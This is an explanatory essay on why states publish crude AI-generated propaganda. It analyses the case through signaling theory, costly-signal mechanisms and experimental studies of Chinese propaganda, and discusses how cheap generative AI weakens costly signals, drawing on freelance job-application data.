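# State AI influence operations meant to signal resolve

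## Influence operations, signals and resolve

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or other actor to affect what an audience thinks or does through communication. States ran such operations long before the internet, and many now use generative AI to make the material. Researchers mostly assume that the sender wants the audience to believe the message, but some governments put their own names on AI content so crude or easy to check that few people are likely to believe it. One explanation comes from signaling theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how people and states prove things about themselves. On this view, the government publishes the content to show its strength or willingness to fight, which doesn't require anyone to believe what the content claims.

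On 30 August 2026, a few hours after the US and Iran traded strikes, US President Donald Trump posted a video of explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's oil export hub, with a caption saying the island was being blown to smithereens. *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026), a Reuters story in the Irish Examiner, reported that there was still no evidence of an attack on Kharg several hours after the post. UNN's *Trump claimed the destruction of Iran's oil hub on Kharg Island* (2026) relayed Reuters' judgement that AI had most likely made the video. The destruction of an oil terminal is hard to fake, which raises the question of why a head of state would publish a claim that so few people would go on believing.

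Trump may not have meant the video as a signal. Walker (2026), in *Trump Shares AI Video*, noted that it was not immediately clear whether he thought it was real, and a president who shares a fake by mistake is not signaling anything on purpose. But if Trump knew it was fake, an official in Tehran who also recognized this could still have learned that the president was happy to be seen, under his own name, wanting Kharg in ruins. Or the official could have concluded that a president who was ready to carry out a real strike would not need to share a fake video of one.

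### Two kinds of belief

Persuasion means getting an audience to accept the claim a message makes, while signaling means acting so that observers learn something about the sender, whether or not they accept the claim. Both fail if they change nobody's beliefs. The Kharg video makes a claim about an island, but the belief the official in Tehran might take away from it is about Trump.

Suppose the official initially sees a 40% chance that Washington is ready to strike Kharg, and thinks a president who was ready would post such a video 90% of the time, while one who was not ready would post it 30% of the time. On seeing the post, the official should raise the estimate to about 67% (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a ready president, against 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for an unready one). This calculation does not depend on whether the explosions are real. If the two frequencies were swapped, so that presidents posted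 mostly when they had decided against a strike, the same post should lower the estimate from 40% to about 18%. If both kinds of president were equally likely to post, the official would learn nothing. A viewer who rejects a video as fake can therefore reasonably conclude that the government behind it is determined, conclude that it is desperate, or draw no conclusion.

Observers usually want to know about a sender's resolve or its capability. Resolve is willingness to accept losses, including those of war, rather than give way. Capability is the means to carry out a threat or keep control. Tehran already knew that American bombers can wreck an oil terminal, so if the Kharg post carried information, it was about resolve. A government that fakes footage of its own missiles hitting their targets is more likely to be trying to show capability. A bluff is a display meant to make the sender look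 stronger or more resolved than it is. Bluffing is different from lying about facts, because a faked video can accompany a sincere threat and genuine footage of a parade can be a bluff.

Observers can draw conclusions about a sender only if they know, or think they know, who it is. Overt content carries the state's name, as posts from Iran's embassy accounts on X do. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* confirmed that those accounts are official by matching them to a list on the foreign ministry's website. A covert operation hides the state's part in it, so it can hardly show a government's resolve unless somebody exposes it.

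This is one reason the signaling explanation has had little place in work on AI misuse. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive" efforts to influence a target audience's opinions. An embassy that openly posts an obvious AI cartoon is probably not running an influence operation in this sense, though it is in the wider sense given above. In practice, many campaigns are partly overt and partly covert. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein argue that well-resourced states now combine both approaches, according to the McCourt School's summary of their research, *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*. Fake accounts inflate the likes on posts that states publish openly, and state broadcasters cite "journalists" whom the state's own troll factories invented.

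### Who the observers are

A foreign adversary wants to know whether the government will fight or back down. The sender's own citizens want to know whether the government is still in control and what would happen to anyone who defied it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang's account of Chinese propaganda as a display of strength concerns this domestic audience. Elites at home (commanders, officials and rich families) and allies abroad (partner governments and armed groups) have to decide whether to stay with the leadership, and they may care less about its resolve than about its chances of success.

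The last audience is the officials who fund these operations and want to see results for their money. An operation can satisfy them even if it fails with every other audience. Goldstein and colleagues point to historical research showing that intelligence agencies have inflated the impact of their influence operations for bureaucratic gain, which is possible because the real impact is hard to measure.

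It is often hard to tell which of these audiences a piece of content was made for, though its language and channel help somewhat. The White House fills its memes with clips from American television and sport, and McNeil of the Associated Press judges that they are aimed at Americans. Explosive Media, which makes pro-Iranian AI videos in the style of Lego, began in June 2025 with human presenters addressing Farsi speakers in Farsi and only later turned to an English-speaking audience, according to Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry. In April 2026 an internet blackout still cut off most Iranians, so Iranian embassies posting on X could do little to impress them directly. But the state had other ways to reach people at home. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* shows an animation of American soldiers'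 coffins playing at a state-run rally in Tehran that month.

The audiences also watch one another, and this can spoil a signal. If an adversary can explain a belligerent post as an attempt to please the president's supporters, then a resolved president and an irresolute one would both have reason to publish it. The two frequencies above then move closer together, and the adversary learns less. An adversary may therefore learn very little from a post that is obviously meant for the domestic audience, because it works well on that audience.

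### Cheap talk and four kinds of cost

Whether or not a state is ready to fight, it has reason to tell its rival that it is, because a rival that believes it might back off. The rival therefore has little reason to trust the message. Such messages are cheap talk, meaning they require about the same sacrifice from every kind of sender, usually a small one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example.

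A costly signal requires a sacrifice that a weak or irresolute state would find too great. The sacrifice must exceed what an irresolute state would gain from being taken for a resolved one, but still be worthwhile for a state that does care about the outcome. If both kinds of state would willingly make the sacrifice, the signal is uninformative, however large the sacrifice is.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to attach costs to a signal, sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) pointed out that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four possible mechanisms, only two of which already had names in the literature.

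| | The sender bears the cost in any case | The cost depends on whether the sender carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost falls when the signal goes out** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Cost falls later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Sunk costs* are incurred when the signal is sent, and the sender cannot recover them by fighting or by backing down. The textbook example is mobilising troops in a crisis, since a state unwilling to fight would supposedly not spend the money. But mobilising troops also makes victory more likely, so it is not purely a sunk cost. Pure examples are very rare. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (Altman and Quek, 2024) reviews the cases that international relations scholars usually cite and finds almost none that are clear-cut. It argues that a state with resources to spare can put them to better use, such as improving its odds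 in a war or paying some of the war's costs in advance. This is a problem for any account of propaganda that treats lavish spending as proof of strength in itself.

A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down. Fearon saw this in the crisis over Haiti, where President Clinton's very public military mobilisation made calling off the intervention damaging at home and abroad. The case was mixed, because moving an army also cost money whether or not Clinton backed down.

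*Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever the adversary does. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost, but the guards, maintenance and specialist staff the base needs while it stays open are installment costs. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year, and the base also carries the risk of an accident or a lost warhead. The sender may stop paying, which weakens the signal because an observer has to guess how long the payments will continue.

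*Reducible costs*, the least intuitive kind, are incurred up front and partly recovered if the sender carries out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are of little use in peacetime but save lives in a war. A government that builds them would lose fewer people in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable even though its chances of winning are the same. During the Cuban missile crisis, on 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the dependents of American personnel at Guantanamo had left the base. Days later, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Neither step would have helped the United States win a war. Quek notes that the hospital report was among the key items Khrushchev received just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement.

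Most of the argument about tying hands depends on *audience costs*, the penalties a leader faces when people who heard a threat or promise see the leader go back on it. Voters may punish the leader, and other governments may doubt the leader's word the next time. In Fearon's model, these costs are effective enough that leaders never bluff. If irresolute leaders could gain by sending some signal, they would send it, adversaries would stop believing it, and the gain would disappear. Leaders in the model also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war because a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up fighting. Fearon recognised that real leaders sometimes bluff and left open why the logic does not always hold.

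Scholars long thought that democracies could signal resolve more credibly, since voters can remove a leader who backs down. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that this underestimates how far leaders elsewhere answer to people at home. In her account, a leader's accountability depends on whether domestic groups can and will act together to punish the leader, and whether they object to backing down in the first place. If Weeks is right, Beijing and Tehran can also make threats more credible by risking punishment at home if they back down. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, raises a more basic doubt about whether audience costs matter much for any government. He studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

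The experimental evidence supports the theory better, but only in part. Quek had 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw only one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible under every mechanism, but a cost of 2 did so only when the cost was reducible. The participants were ordinary people judging imaginary countries, but *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament in which both sunk costs and tied hands shaped their assessments of resolve. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants played a bargaining game. Players with high resolve sank costs more often, but their opponents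 were no more likely to give way.

Theory and most of the experiments suggest that cheap gestures should be worth very little as signals, yet states make them constantly. The political scientist Robert Jervis remarked in 1970 that Kennedy's moves in the 1961 Berlin crisis were cheap and did not much improve the US military position, yet much of international politics consists of such moves. Quek replies that many apparently cheap gestures carry hidden installment or reducible costs. Kennedy's moves over Berlin, for instance, included a civil defence programme.

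It is hard to find anything of the kind in an AI video, which costs almost nothing to make and nothing to maintain, and does not make a war cheaper to fight. The remaining possibility is that posting one ties a leader's hands. A leader who publishes under his own name at least gives people something to hold him to, which an anonymous account cannot do. But an audience can punish him for backing down only if it can tell what he committed to, and the Kharg post contained no demand, deadline or condition. According to Lrytas' *D. Trumpas paskelbė DI sukurtą vaizdo įrašą* (2026), it was not even clear whether the post was a threat. If Tehran learns anything from such a post, it probably does so by drawing on what it already knows about when this president posts such things and what he tends to do afterwards.

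### Other reasons to publish

A government might have different aims in publishing content that few people take literally. The first to consider is persuasion, since even implausible content can persuade. After Trump posted an image that seemed to show himself as Jesus, Iran's embassy in Tajikistan published an AI video in which Jesus knocks Trump into a pit of fire. No viewer would mistake the video for footage, but the embassy did not need them to, because it was using satire to make a claim about Trump's character. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, interprets Iran's memes as an attempt to undercut American soft power and make people more reluctant to support military action.

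*Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) concludes that the memes have changed Iran's image from repressive theocracy to witty underdog. Viewers who warm to Iran because they like how the videos portray it have been persuaded by the content. Although this changes their beliefs about the sender, it is not signaling, because a signal works through the decision to send it. Sikora and Bodnar counted roughly 900 million views and 22 million likes over 50 days. These figures do not show what viewers came to think of Iran, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that such figures are a poor measure of influence.

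A propagandist can distract people from a damaging story without convincing them of anything, because attention on social media is scarce and lurid material can fill it. Flooding is a more general attack, in which the sender puts out so much dubious material that people give up trying to sort the true from the false. Josh Goldstein has observed that state propaganda sometimes aims to make people disengage from a topic altogether. Crude AI content would suit both distraction and flooding, since quality hardly matters for either.

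Other content is meant to mobilise people who already agree, by giving them something to share, chant or turn up for. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American personas online, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people came to both. A video that sceptics find ridiculous can still mobilise supporters very well, because it doesn't need to persuade the sceptics.

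Finally, some people may be making these videos for a living. Mr Explosive, one of the creators of the Lego videos, told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer" and had commissioned several projects. His outfit had earlier called itself fully independent. He also said that the government gives him special access to the internet during the blackout. Someone in that position only needs to please the customer, and a high view count probably does that whatever viewers thought of the videos.

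One post can serve several of these aims at once, and its themes do not establish which one the sender intended. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) found that the embassies repeatedly stressed missile retaliation, deterrence and the Strait of Hormuz, as one would expect from a government trying to show resolve. The same accounts also dwelt on martyrdom and civilian deaths, which fits an effort to win sympathy. Better evidence of signaling would come from whether the sender moved ships or troops at the same time, and whether officials on the other side changed their estimate of what it would do next.

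## Chinese political propaganda and the evidence that it signals strength

Most of the evidence for the signaling explanation comes from asking citizens, largely in China, what they think of their own government. Researchers rarely get to ask foreign officials whether propaganda changed their estimate of a rival. The propaganda in these studies consists of newspaper articles, poems, videos and compulsory classes, none of which involved AI.

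### From the Assad cult to a theory of signaling

During Hafez al-Assad's three decades ruling Syria, newspapers and television praised him as the "father", the "gallant knight" and even the country's "premier pharmacist". According to Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), most Syrians did not believe these claims, and neither did the people who wrote them. Wedeen, a political scientist, asked why a government with little money would spend it on such obviously false claims.

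Her answer was that the government did not much care what people believed, as long as they behaved as if they revered Assad. Her article *Acting "As If"* opens with a story she heard during fieldwork. A high-ranking officer visiting a regiment ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. The first had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. The second had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light up the earth with his own face. Probably no one present took these for real dreams. But each soldier saw that the others would say such things when ordered to, and heard himself doing the same.

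The absurdity was useful because a soldier asked to praise something Assad had done well might have answered sincerely, which would have revealed less about the officer's power over him. Wedeen concluded that the cult strengthened Assad by showing that his regime could "compel people to say the ridiculous and to avow the absurd", as quoted in a *Middle East Quarterly* review. The cult also kept critics apart, since a Syrian who privately despised Assad could not tell which neighbours did too. But Wedeen found that Syrians also used the cult's symbols to undermine the government.

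The French historian Paul Veyne described propaganda that doesn't require people to pay attention, in an essay that the blog Abandoned Footnotes discussed in 2015. Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia, but a viewer on the ground can make out only the first two turns of the spiral. Veyne thought the carvings informed nobody. Romans could still see that the column was enormous and excessive, and that Trajan had been able to build it.

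Haifeng Huang turned this idea into a formal model in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). In the model, a government knows whether it is strong or weak at keeping political control, but its citizens do not. The government chooses how much propaganda to produce, and citizens use that amount to revise their opinion of its strength before deciding whether to challenge it. People who join a failed protest can expect punishment, so fewer will join if they think the government is strong. In a passage that Rob Henderson quotes in *The True Purpose of Propaganda*, Huang writes that citizens can infer the type of government from its willingness to produce a lot of propaganda, even if they don't believe the propaganda.

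### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A reputation for strength is worth 10 to any government because it prevents protests, and a reputation for weakness is worth 0. A propaganda campaign costs a strong government 4 and a weak one 15.

| | Runs the campaign and looks strong | Stays quiet and looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong government** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| **Weak government** | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 |

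The strong government runs the campaign and the weak one does not, so citizens who initially thought the two types equally likely can tell which one they have. They can do this even if the campaign's content is uninformative. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types act differently and neither would gain by switching.

Huang argues that the same campaign costs a weak government more because it has fewer resources and is less organised. China's flagship television news programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, goes out nationwide at 7 p.m. every day, although many Chinese people dislike and ridicule it. A government with less control over its broadcasters would have to bribe, threaten or replace them to get the same result. Irritating the public may also be more dangerous for a government that could not put down any protests that followed. None of the studies of Chinese propaganda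 below measures these costs, so the gap between 4 and 15 is an assumption of the theory.

If the weak government's cost fell from 15 to 8, it would gain 2 by running the campaign as well, and citizens would again see a 50% chance that the government is strong. The strong government could respond by doubling its campaign. If this doubled the cost for both types, the strong government would still gain 2 after a cost of 8, while the weak one would face a cost of 16 and stay out. But if a campaign cost both types the same, citizens couldn't tell them apart by a campaign of any size. Both would run it if it cost less than 10, and neither would if it cost more. Cheap AI content could bring the two types' costs closer together.

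Altman and Quek's objection to sunk costs also applies here, because a strong government might do better to spend the 4 on police. The model is most plausible where the campaign costs a strong government very little extra, for instance because it already controls the media for other reasons.

### Students who remembered their lessons

Huang tested the theory on students taking compulsory political education courses at a Chinese university. The students generally regarded these courses as a nuisance. Only 8.0% said they studied for them somewhat actively, and the rest listened casually or not at all, crammed before exams or skipped some classes.

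This lack of enthusiasm helped Huang. If hardly anyone studies the material out of conviction, how much students remember should depend mainly on how much they want good grades, plus a good deal of luck. Huang adjusted for academic standing, family income, Communist Party membership and similar factors, and treated the remaining differences in recall as a measure of how much propaganda each student had absorbed.

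Students who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government than the others, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. UC Merced's *Study: In China, Misinformation Skews Views of Government* reports that the courses had led students to believe in the government's capacity for social control. The model predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the courses worked by persuasion.

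Abandoned Footnotes found the evidence convincing overall but was unsure how the lessons produced the belief. Perhaps more able students judge the government's strength more accurately. A comment under the post, signed "HF" and probably from Huang, replied that the analysis already compares students of similar academic standing. That addresses the concern about ability, but the causation might still run the other way. A student who already thought the government was strong might have learned the official line more carefully and avoided protests.

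### An experiment with hard propaganda

In a later study, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang avoided this problem by randomly assigning what each participant saw. Hard propaganda is crude, heavy-handed official messaging that makes little attempt to convince. In April 2016 Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website and divided them into four groups.

One group saw a poem by an editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, that idolised General Secretary Xi Jinping and dwelt on the sight of his back. Next to it was a photograph of a slogan in which state television declared its absolute loyalty to the Party. A second group read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party and then lost his microblogging account. A third group read a report claiming that 95% of overseas viewers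 were satisfied with that year's Spring Festival Gala, a four-hour television show that many people in China had ridiculed. The control group saw no propaganda.

Everyone then answered five questions about China and its government, including how responsive the government was and whether they would like to move abroad. They also answered a question about their willingness to join a protest, worded using the common code word "collective walk". The table gives each group's difference from the control group.

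| Message | Attitude to country and government (sum of five items, each 0 to 1) | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and slogan | −0.313 | −0.067 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.203 | −0.084 |
| Gala report | −0.053 | −0.059 |
| All three combined | −0.188 | −0.069 |

Taken together, the messages lowered both people's opinion of the government and their willingness to protest against it. Persuasion cannot easily explain that combination. No subgroup came to view the government more favourably, not even people who had said beforehand that China needs a strong government, so the messages did not work by winning over its natural supporters either. Huang calls this the pathology of hard propaganda. It discourages dissent in the short run but reduces goodwill that the government may need if its control weakens.

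The effects were small. Willingness to protest fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the combined attitude score fell by less than 4% of its range. Huang suggests the true effects may be larger, because some participants had probably seen the messages before the experiment.

The larger weakness is that the published results include no measure of how strong people thought the government was. Huang infers that the messages made it seem stronger because willingness to protest fell, but at least one message could have caused that fall in another way. The editorial attacked a rich and famous man whom the authorities had just silenced, and readers may have taken it as a warning about what happens to critics. That would be an ordinary threat, which works because people believe it. The gala report is a cleaner test because it threatens nobody. Willingness to protest fell by 0.059 among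 people shown the report, but with a standard error of 0.034 the result is only suggestive.

### What people think their neighbours believe

In July and August 2018 Huang and a co-author did ask about strength, in an experiment with 895 Chinese internet users. They showed most participants one item from state media: a polished one-minute video about China's progress, an article on the country's generosity with its planned space station, an article calling China the world's largest democracy, or an article about the worldwide popularity of a book by Xi. Participants rated the government's ability to maintain stability, said how much they supported the government and whether they would protest, and then guessed how an average person would answer after seeing the same material.

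None of the four items raised participants' ratings of the government's ability to maintain stability, and none reduced their overall willingness to protest, whereas the hard propaganda of 2016 had reduced it. These results count against the signaling theory, though perhaps not strongly, because the theory is about hard propaganda and the items included an attractive video.

Participants did change their minds about other people. They thought the average person would rate the government's ability to maintain stability 6.7 percentage points higher. They also thought the average person's support for the government would rise by 9.2 points, more than twice the 3.9-point rise in their own support, and that others would be less willing to protest. Protest is safer in a crowd, so people who expect others to stay at home have good reason to do the same. Huang and the co-author estimated that this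 expectation did make participants less willing to protest. But two of the items, on the space station and Xi's book, also seem to have made people more willing to protest for some other reason, which cancelled out the effect. These estimates assume that people's guesses about others shaped their own intentions. But participants had reported their own intentions first, so some may have based their guesses on those intentions.

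Little's *Propaganda and Credulity* (2017) presents a theoretical model of a related mechanism. In the model, some citizens believe what the government tells them. The rest know it is lying, but they want to act as most people do and know that the credulous will act on the lie, so they act on it too. If the wish to coordinate is strong enough, informed citizens behave almost exactly like credulous ones.

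In Huang's 2015 model, propaganda can work even if nobody believes it, while Little's model requires some believers. The 2018 experiment suggests an intermediate possibility, in which nobody believes the propaganda but it still discourages protest because everyone assumes that someone else believes it.

### State newspapers around the world

Surveys record what people say they would do, and people in an authoritarian country may not answer honestly. *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), a book by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, draws on much broader evidence. The Carters collected more than eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries, a country count taken from Huang's 2024 review of the book.

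In their theory, the style of propaganda depends on elections. Autocrats who have to win at least partly meaningful elections need public support, so their newspapers have to earn credibility by admitting some bad news and policy failures. An autocrat without such elections can print absurd praise, which shows citizens that he rules by coercion and does not need their support. In this second group of countries, state newspapers were about four times as favourable to the government as Fox News is to the Republican Party.

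The Carters also ran a list experiment in China, a method for measuring opinions that are dangerous to express openly. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, which conceals their individual opinions, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. According to *CDDRL Affiliated Scholars Build the World's Largest Autocratic Propaganda Dataset*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, the Carters found no evidence that propaganda had changed what citizens believed, though exposure could make them less inclined to protest by reminding them to be afraid.

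Across countries, more pro-government propaganda was associated with fewer protests the next day. Huang welcomes this finding as an advance because it concerns actual protests, but finds the speed of the effect a little surprising. He also questions a finding that the *Workers' Daily* reduced protests in eastern China. Few people read this newspaper, and its posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, often get no comments, so any signal it sends should not deter many people.

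Huang also doubts that elections are the underlying cause. In Gabon in the 1990s, student protests, strikes and pressure from France weakened President Bongo, who then accepted term limits and legalised independent newspapers. State media became less crude over the same period. This shift in the balance of power could explain both the new constraints and the softer propaganda. This explanation is closer to the worked example above, where a government's strength determines whether it has the resources to run the campaign.

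### Why make propaganda that people like?

The Chinese government produces a great deal of soft propaganda, polished or entertaining official messaging meant to win sympathy, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to look strong. There is also evidence that persuasion works. A politics curriculum that Chinese high schools began to introduce in 2004 was very successful at getting students to trust the government and turn away from Western values, according to research reported by the Washington Free Beacon. These were school lessons rather than entertainment. University courses left Huang's students unmoved, but the high school students were younger, and their lessons may have been better made. Other researchers have found that soft propaganda can build emotional attachment to a government, and that Chinese state media can persuade foreign audiences.

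A government can want its propaganda both to persuade and to signal strength. Coercion is expensive, and people who like their government need less of it. Huang accepts that subtler propaganda can be persuasive, but suggests that governments turn to crude, "hard" propaganda when they need a quicker effect. He points out that China's crude campaign of the mid-2010s coincided with slowing economic growth. This is awkward for the signaling model, because if governments turn to hard propaganda when they feel threatened, citizens who notice the pattern should begin to take it as a sign of weakness.

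Huang also offers a more mundane explanation, that lower-level officials used to old-fashioned methods find hard propaganda easier to produce. If so, some of it may be an unintended signal, although citizens could still learn from their government's ability to impose it on them.

A defender of the signaling theory might reply that soft propaganda shows strength too, since a polished film takes money and talent. This is surely right sometimes. In early 2020 Chinese state media live-streamed the construction of two emergency hospitals in Wuhan, and tens of millions of people watched. The broadcasts presented the government as able to get things done and gave viewers good evidence that it was. But if both crude and polished content count as signs of strength, it is hard to say what content would count against the theory.

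### A test during a crisis

In *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) used China's sudden abandonment of its zero-COVID policy to test both kinds of propaganda while the government was under pressure. Protests against the policy spread in November 2022, and in early December the authorities dropped nearly all its restrictions. State media had praised the policy for almost three years and now had to promote its opposite.

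Yang and Zhu surveyed 3,314 people that December, using real excerpts from Xinhua. Two groups read a text in favour of reopening, one in a soft version and the other in a hard version. The soft version cited medical experts who compared the Omicron variant to seasonal flu, while the hard version consisted of wooden, threatening slogans ordering the change. Two more groups first read a November text that defended zero-COVID in the same style, then read the same reopening texts. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. All the questions used seven-point scales.

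None of the texts improved people's opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic, and the contradictory pair of soft texts lowered it by 0.163 points. Yang and Zhu had predicted this, because soft propaganda relies on giving reasons, and the reasons for reopening undermine the earlier reasons for locking down.

The contradictory hard texts instead made people less willing to join a protest against a local lockdown, by 0.230 points, without clearly changing their opinion of the government's performance. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government that reverses itself without embarrassment shows how completely it dominates public debate. This resembles Wedeen's account of Syria, in which the absurdity of the claims helped make the cult effective.

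Hard propaganda was less effective when people read only the order to reopen. Willingness to protest fell by just 0.088 points, which could easily be chance, and people became more likely to think that the state would see such a protest as rightful, by 0.241 points. The central government had called for reopening, so anyone resisting a local lockdown could claim to be on its side. Readers had evidently paid attention to what the text said, which a theory based only on the volume and crudeness of propaganda cannot explain. However, the difference between the two hard conditions in willingness to protest, 0.142 points, is weak evidence because it may itself be chance.

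Participants may also have hidden their real views, as in any such survey. Yang and Zhu reply that this hardly matters to the government, which can stay in power if people are too frightened to say what they think. But it matters for the signaling theory, because someone who answers "I wouldn't protest" may have concluded that the government is strong, or may just be worried that someone could read the answers.

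### From citizens to foreign governments

All of these studies concern people living under the government that makes the propaganda, and most of them measure willingness to protest. A foreign ministry has to judge whether that government would accept the losses of a war. If Beijing can put the same programme on every television in the country, it evidently controls Chinese broadcasting firmly, but that is little evidence of how many ships it would be willing to lose over Taiwan. None of the studies measured foreign officials' estimates of Chinese resolve, so applying the results to those officials is an inference.

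Some of these mechanisms clearly do not apply to foreign audiences. Chinese citizens have to wonder whether others will join them in the street and what the police will do if they don't, but American and Taiwanese officials face neither problem. Foreign officials can watch Chinese citizens recite slogans, but Beijing can't make them join in, as the Syrian officer could with his soldiers. The Carters also argue that absurd propaganda signals power only when its absurdity is common knowledge. They therefore expect coverage of foreign news, which readers are less able to judge, to vary less between different kinds of autocracy. A foreign analyst reading a poem about Xi's back might likewise struggle to tell how ridiculous it sounds in Chinese, or mistake it for sincere enthusiasm.

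Control at home plausibly goes together with resolve abroad, because a government that can prevent protests may be able to keep fighting after heavy losses that would bring down a weaker one. If so, propaganda that proves its control should also make its threats somewhat more believable.

But the same control over the media also makes it easier for the government to back down. In December 2022 Chinese state media reversed their position on zero-COVID, the country's most important policy, within weeks. A government that can do this has less to fear from going back on a threat, so its public threats commit it less. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese state media escalated their warnings until war seemed almost inevitable. Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*, threatened on Twitter that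 China might shoot down her plane. The visit went ahead without incident. Many Chinese nationalists complained publicly, but the prospect of their anger had not made the government act on the warnings. Anyone who had taken Beijing's control of its media as evidence that it would use force would have been wrong.

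## How cheap AI content weakens a costly signal

In Huang's model, citizens can infer a government's strength from its propaganda because a weak government could not afford as much of it. Generative AI threatens this inference by making propaganda nearly free. Goldstein and colleagues calculated that if a propagandist uses a public model, or reuses its own for enough campaigns, the cost of generating each post approaches that of the electricity. Most of the remaining expense goes to paying the person who checks the output. If that person could write five posts an hour or review sixty, AI would save money when more than one in twelve generated posts was usable.

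Renée DiResta warned in a *Time* essay that generative AI makes it easy to produce polished propaganda at scale, according to Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026). A slick film is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that money and talent went into it.

### When a fall in costs matters

In the worked example above, a reputation for strength was worth 10, and the campaign that earned it cost a strong government 4 and a weak one 15. Suppose AI cuts both costs by 90%, to 0.4 and 1.5. The weak government would now gain 8.5 by passing for strong, so it runs the campaign too, and citizens who see the campaign are back to a 50% chance that their government is strong. A half-convinced public may be worth only 5, but the strong government still gains 4.6 and the weak one 3.5. Both do better than they would by staying quiet, which would mark them as weak. Economists call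 this pooling, because both types send the same signal and observers learn nothing from it.

The strong government could run seven campaigns at a cost of 2.8. Matching them would cost the weak government 10.5, more than the reputation is worth, so citizens could tell the two apart again. The signal can therefore survive a fall in costs if the strong government keeps its proportional advantage and citizens notice the extra volume. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find a similar inflation in a model of workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When weaker workers buy it, stronger ones have to meet a higher standard, and unless AI is very cheap, the strongest work harder than before.

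But the strong government may not keep its advantage, since a weak government can rent the same AI model at the same price. If a campaign cost the strong government 0.40 and the weak one 0.42, the strong government would have to run 24 campaigns before the weak one stopped copying it, and would pay 9.6 for a reputation worth 10. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models job applicants of differing ability and assumes that AI saves the less able ones more effort. The two groups can end up submitting identical applications, because the able ones would gain too little from standing out to justify the effort. Volume also has a practical limit, since few people would notice the difference between seven hundred AI videos and seven thousand.

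### Evidence from freelance job applications

The best measurements of a costly signal becoming easy to send come from the market for freelance programmers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them. Employers could not see who had used it.

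Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and their application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. They also had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read and understood the job post. Proposals copied almost word for word from the worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring.

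Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and this also held among proposals by the same worker. Among workers who won jobs, those who had spent longer applying were also more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

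For jobs posted after late March 2024, that figure was only $14.85. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that workers spent longer on tended to score lower. A high score no longer predicted good work. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal. Part of the fall in employers' response may have come from employers reading each application less carefully, since the average job now attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

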